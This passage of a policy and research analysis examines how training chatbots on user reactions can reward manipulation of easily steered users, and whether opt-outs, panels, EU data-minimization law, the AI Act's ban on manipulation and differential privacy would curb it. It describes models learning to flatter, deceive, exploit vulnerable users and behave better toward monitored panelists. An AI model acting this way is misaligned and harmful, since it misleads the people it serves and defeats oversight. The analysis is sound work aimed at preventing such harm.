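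steerable users: 20,000 × 0.95 = 19,000

other users: 980,000 × 0.70 = 686,000

so the steerable share rises from 2% to 19,000 / 705,000, or about 2.7%. All three rates are invented, and no study seems to have measured whether people who are easy to steer opt out less. Different assumptions can reverse the result:

| Others who opt out | Steerable users who opt out | Steerable share of those who remain |
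|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 5% | 4.6% |
| 30% | 30% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.5% |

The last row is also possible. People in distress tell chatbots things they would hate a stranger to read, so they may have the strongest reason to opt out. Rules for minors could have a similar effect if young people are easier to steer. For example, OpenAI lets a parent manage the training setting on a linked teenager's account. Caution about privacy may also have little to do with resistance to influence, since a programmer who checks every setting can still enjoy flattery about their business plan.

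A rise from 2% to 2.7% would usually make little difference to training. Suppose a form of steering raises the chance of a good reaction by 40 percentage points among steerable users and lowers it by one point among everyone else. If the model treats all users alike, the average change in good reactions is

before the opt-outs: 0.02 × 0.4 − 0.98 × 0.01 = −0.0018

after the opt-outs: 0.027 × 0.4 − 0.973 × 0.01 = +0.0011

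Training would have discouraged the steering before, and now it encourages it. But I chose numbers close to the break-even point.

Opt-outs change the direction only if the gain among steerable users is between about 36 and 49 times the loss among the others.

If the model can recognize steerable users, their share of the data matters even less, because it can steer them and leave everyone else alone. Learning to do this takes enough examples, but the opt-outs only reduce the number of steerable users in the data from 20,000 to 19,000, which would hardly hinder it. Opting out does change the mix of users, but that is a smaller problem than the fact that everyone who opts out still gets the resulting model.

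### Asking first, or recruiting a panel

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* recommends that lawmakers require companies to ask people to opt in to training. Google already does this for one kind of data. It trains on audio and on recordings from Gemini Live, its voice and video feature, only if the user submits feedback or turns on a setting that allows it.

If collection were off by default, fewer people would train a model without agreeing to it. Those who opted in might still not realize that their reactions count as ratings, unless the request explained this. The company would also be relying on volunteers, who may not be typical users. If 5% of ordinary users opt in but 10% of steerable users do, because the most devoted users are the most willing to help, the steerable share rises to 2,000 / 51,000, or 3.9%. If only 2% of steerable users opt in, it falls to 0.8%. Asking first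 is fairer to the people who supply the data, but whether it makes the model less manipulative depends on which users opt in.

The company would have more control over the mix of users if it recruited a panel. It could invite a random sample of users, pay them, and explain that their reactions will train the model. They would still use the chatbot for their own needs, which outside raters cannot do. Such a panel is practical, since Velez and colleagues kept about 3,000 people on a purpose-built assistant for roughly three months. But it costs far more than collecting logs.

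The main advantage of a panel is that the company could learn things the panelists did not notice at the time. It could show them that a booking had failed and ask them to rate the conversation again. It could ask in October whether the tax advice they liked in April had been right. To measure effects on beliefs or mood, it could randomly split the panel between two versions of the chatbot and compare how the groups changed, without relying on anyone to recognize the influence.

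Panelists who know about the training may behave differently, as listeners did in Cen and colleagues' music experiment, and people who accept the invitation may differ from those who decline. A panel can also be too small to reveal harm to a minority. Suppose 10,000 panelists are split evenly between two versions, with 100 steerable users in each half, and one version raises the share of steerable users who later regret following its advice from 20% to 40%. If everyone else's rate stays at 20%, the overall rate for that version rises by only 0.4 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves the difference between the halves by about 0.8. The 20-point difference would be clear among the steerable users alone, but the company would first have to know who they were.

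## What collecting less data changes

Data minimization limits what a company collects, links and keeps about everyone, whereas a paid panel lets it learn more about a few people who have agreed to it. Unlike an opt-out, data minimization does not depend on users finding a setting. It could weaken the first premise of the selection argument, because a company cannot train on a reaction it never recorded. But the company may need the same records to find out whether its chatbot misleads people.

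### What European law asks of a company

Data minimization is a legal duty under Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. How much a company may collect therefore depends on its purpose. Finding out why an app crashes requires error logs, but a company that wants to "improve the assistant" can argue for recording almost anything users do.

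The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, applied the principle to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The EDPB accepts that developing a chatbot can be a legitimate interest, a legal basis that does not require consent. But the company must show that the data serve this purpose and that no less intrusive method would work just as well. It must also weigh its interest against users' rights, including whether users could reasonably expect the processing, and a line in the privacy policy is not enough to establish that they could. The EDPB adds that it may matter whether a person's data affect only their own service or change the service for all customers, as training on reactions does.

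The opinion leaves national authorities to apply the general test to reading time and regenerations, without singling them out as data that need their own justification. A company might easily pass the necessity part of that test. Chang and colleagues' reward model predicted preferences better with behavioral data than from text alone, so a company could argue that text is not enough. That argument is easier to make for signals that reveal more about people's preferences.

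Users' expectations may be a bigger obstacle. The EDPB cites a 2023 case involving Meta, in which the EU's Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' rights, given how extensive the processing was and that users could not reasonably expect it. The case was not about chatbots, but few people expect the time they spend reading a paragraph to be used to train a model.

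According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, the opinion also leaves out profiling and the question of when a company may reuse data for a new purpose. It therefore gives little guidance on models that treat users differently, or on using reactions as a reward when the company first collected them to run the service.

### A reform that would make training easier

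In October 2026, EU governments agreed on their position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new Article 88bis would state explicitly that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, though people would keep the right to object. The same governments had opposed such an article in April (Agence Europe, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, so the text may still change.

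The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the article would make AI processing automatically lawful, even for chats written decades ago, and that its safeguards add nothing to existing law. KIberblick reads the article more cautiously and says companies would still have to weigh their interests against users' rights. On either reading, the article deals with whether a company may use personal data at all. The duty to use no more than necessary is separate and would probably survive.

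Another proposed article could take some training data outside the GDPR. Pseudonymous data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people it describes. A developer that bought pseudonymous logs of users' reactions might then have no duty to minimize them, although a model trained on them would learn the same habits.

The part of the package about cookies comes closest to regulating reading time. Companies generally need consent to store or read information on a person's device. The governments want to exempt audience measurement if the results are anonymous and aggregated and the company uses them for nothing else. If timing how long someone looks at a paragraph counts as reading from their device, the exemption would let a company calculate average reading times without consent, but not put individual times into a training set. The rule probably would not affect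 regenerations, because pressing the regenerate button sends the company an ordinary request.

### Whether the ban on manipulation covers learned influence

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act restricts manipulation directly, by banning AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if certain other conditions hold. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) apply the ban even to systems that manipulate people without anyone intending it, despite the word "purposefully". This includes systems that learned to manipulate because human feedback "can be 'gamed'". The Commission cites a 2023 paper in which Carroll and colleagues warned that a system might earn approval, clicks or watch time by manipulating people.

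The ban thus covers the mechanism in the selection argument but probably few of its results, because it applies only if a technique substantially impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Telling a recovering addict to take methamphetamine, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did in a simulation, could well meet these conditions. Praising a mediocre plan for a café or steering someone toward a sponsored novel usually would not.

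Regulators can consider the effect on particular individuals when a system tailors its manipulation, so good advice to 98% of users would not excuse harmful advice to the rest. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerable people covers only vulnerability due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances, so a lonely but healthy and prosperous adult would have to rely on the general ban on manipulation.

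The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the combined conditions as a high threshold. The European Commission recommends a narrow reading because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" does not count as purposeful if the provider took appropriate precautions against significant harm. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines also list companion apps designed to increase engagement as unlikely to cause significant harm, provided they do not manipulate or deceive. Chai's goal of longer conversations would therefore not break the rule by itself, but pleas that exploit a dependent user might.

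### Leaving reactions out of the reward

Nobody seems to have tested how any data minimization measure affects manipulation, except in one variant of Williams and colleagues' experiment, so we have to infer the likely effects from the selection argument.

If a company stops recording reading time and return visits, training no longer rewards influence that works only by holding people's attention. But those signals can also lower the reward for influence that people like at first. The invented example below compares a reward that weights ratings and return visits equally with one that uses ratings alone.

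| Behavior | Change in good ratings | Change in return visits | Combined reward | Ratings alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleading with users to stay | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Flattery that users tire of | +0.05 | −0.08 | −0.015 | +0.05 |

Dropping return visits from the feedback removes the incentive to plead but creates one to flatter. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, covert persuasion made people slightly less willing to keep using the platform, so dropping return visits could also discard a signal that counts against it. The company would have to keep return visits out of its A/B tests too, or it would still select for them.

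A company could also keep collecting feedback but use it only to find faults. If thousands of users complain about invented citations, engineers can write a test that detects invented citations and train the model on correct answers. A thumbs-up would then not raise the model's reward, so the reward would no longer include g, the gain from pleasing people in the formula g − d × c.

Reading a sample of complaints to find faults takes much less data than training a reward model. In a random sample of 1,000 complaints, a fault that appears in 1% of complaints will turn up about ten times, and the chance of missing it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. But complaints reveal only the faults people notice. If the company then judges each new version by whether complaints fall, it will again favor versions whose faults are harder to see.

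### Removing profiles and deleting data sooner

Removing user profiles and remembered details from training examples makes it harder for a model to learn whom it can mislead. In the formula, each person's chance of noticing, d, becomes harder to predict. If only the profile reveals that someone is gullible, training without it cannot connect gullibility with good ratings.

But the conversation usually contains other clues, and Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to use them when it had no profiles. The post *Targeted manipulation and deception emerge when optimizing* predicts that a model trained on enough data will pick up any difference in users' backgrounds or first messages. A model might also apply what it learned in a product with memory. If it learned from chats that people who call it their only friend reward indulgence, it could also indulge a user whose memory note mentions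 loneliness.

Replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, another measure described in the EDPB's opinion, would do even less to prevent targeting. It protects people's identities, but a model can detect that someone is desperate for approval without identifying them.

A short retention period limits what a company can do with old conversations, such as selling them or training a later model on them. It barely affects training that has already happened. Composer, for example, receives feedback within an hour, so deleting the logs after 30 days would not change its rewards.

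A delay before training could help more. The EDPB suggests waiting for a reasonable time between collecting data and using them, so that people can exercise their rights. A process that releases a new model every five hours leaves almost no time for that. Waiting would also allow some delayed harm to come to light. Suppose that falsely confirming a booking has a gain of 0.1, a noticed lie has a penalty of 0.4, and nobody notices the lie during the chat. If the company trains that night, the lie earns 0.1. If it waits a month and 30% of users have complained by then, the expected reward is

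0.1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.02

so training now discourages the lie. But this works only if the company has kept the original chat and can link the complaint to it.

### Hiding one person but not 20,000

A company can also keep only aggregate figures, such as the share of good ratings for each version of its chatbot. It then cannot train a reward model on individual answers, but it can still use A/B tests to choose the version with the highest share, which is a less precise form of selection.

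Differential privacy allows a company to train on individual data while limiting how much any one person can affect the result. A randomized procedure M is differentially private with strength ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set of results S,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so one person's data can make any result at most about 11% more likely. Engineers achieve this by capping each person's contribution and adding random noise. The protection should apply per person, not just per conversation, because someone with 500 conversations could otherwise have 500 times the influence.

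Suppose a company counts how many users react well to an answer that steers people toward a product. At ε = 0.1, the standard method adds noise that typically moves the count by about 14. One person can change the count by only 1, so the noise hides any one person's reaction. But if 60% of 20,000 steerable users react well to the answer, compared with 50% for a plain answer, steering adds 2,000 to the count, which is too many for the noise to hide. A group of 20 such users would add only two, which the noise would hide. Training a model involves many such calculations and requires more noise for the same guarantee, but a large enough group will still have an effect larger than the noise.

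Differential privacy's guarantee weakens for groups. For k people, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). With ε = 0.1 and 20,000 people, that is e²⁰⁰⁰, which is too large to rule anything out. This is intentional, because researchers want to show that smokers get cancer more often without revealing who smokes. In the same way, a chatbot can learn that people who write in a certain way reward indulgence, and then indulge someone who writes that way but never contributed any data. The EDPB recommends differential privacy to keep people from being identified, which is different from protecting them from manipulation.

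As a side effect, the cap on each person's contribution keeps a few enthusiastic users from deciding how the chatbot treats everyone. In the earlier invented example, 1% of users gave about half of all hearts. If each person receives 100 replies and the company counts at most one heart per person, that group's share falls to about 17%.

### Evidence that disappears with the data

A company can detect influence that users don't notice only by following people over time. Each way of doing this requires data that some form of data minimization would remove.

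| Evidence of harm | What the company must keep | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| People regret following earlier advice | The conversation and a way to contact the person | Deleting chats quickly |
| Beliefs or mood change over months | Survey answers linked to the person and the version they used | Refusing to link records |
| People leave one version sooner than another | Group assignments and visits | Not recording return visits |
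| A small group fares worse than others | Traits that identify the group | Deleting profiles |

Some checks need no personal data. Meta could have found its chatbot's misplaced farewells by sending each version the same invented messages. Where this method works as well as studying users, the necessity test favors it. But it shows only how a model behaves. Learning whether an answer made someone more dependent or less willing to apologize requires information about that person, usually from more than one day.

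A company could therefore make the problem worse by collecting and keeping less data. Suppose it stops recording return visits and deletes chats after 30 days, but keeps training on each day's thumbs-up ratings. Those ratings still reward flattery, and the company no longer has the records that might have shown people relying on bad advice.

The same gap would weaken the AI Act's ban. To apply it, regulators need a plausible link between a technique and its effects, and the European Commission expects them to consider information about how the system affects people in real life. If nobody has kept that information, it would be harder for regulators to prove manipulation and for the company to show that its precautions worked.

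Data protection law can allow checking. The EDPB accepts that a company may process personal data to avoid bias and errors if it names this purpose clearly and cannot achieve it with anonymous or synthetic data. It also recognizes that a company may sometimes have good reason to link different data about one person. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection* explains that, under the GDPR, reusing data for scientific research or statistics can be compatible with the original purpose.

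European lawmakers have accepted a similar trade-off for discrimination. A company cannot test whether a system treats ethnic groups equally without knowing who belongs to which group. During the 2026 revision of the AI Act, governments wanted to allow the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias only where strictly necessary, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. A rule on manipulation could likewise allow the use of sensitive data only where strictly necessary to detect it.

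### Less data for training, more from volunteers

A company could use separate data for training and for checking for harm. It would train on ratings from paid raters and on automatic checks, and use product feedback only to find faults. It would delete most users' chats quickly and would not track their visits. To check for harm, it would follow a small group of people who had agreed to longer retention of their data, surveys and random assignment to different versions. With ten million users and a group of 10,000, it would hold linked histories for one user in a thousand.

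This design creates less incentive to influence users than full logging does, and it offers a better chance of finding influence than minimization alone. However, the company would lose reactions that can make a chatbot more helpful, and paid raters approve some misleading answers too. Volunteers may also be more alert than other users, so the panel could underestimate the harm.

The choice of panelists matters more than their number. In the earlier panel example, 2% of users were steerable, and one version of the chatbot doubled the share of steerable users who regretted its advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase in a random sample, the company would need about 160,000 people per version. If it could recruit only steerable users, it would need about 80. It can't identify them that precisely, but it could invite people who say they depend on the chatbot or are struggling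 with an addiction. If half of those recruits were steerable, it would need about 300 per version. Some of the information they disclose would be health data, which calls for explicit consent and strong protection.

The company should not use the panel's answers as a new reward. If it trained the model to reduce reported regret, the model could learn to give advice that people don't regret only because they never discover what was wrong with it. Even using the panel's results to choose which version to release would create some of the same pressure, so the company should change its questions from time to time and bring in new panelists. It should also keep any sign of who is on the panel out of the text the model reads. Otherwise, selection could favor a version that treats panelists better than everyone else.
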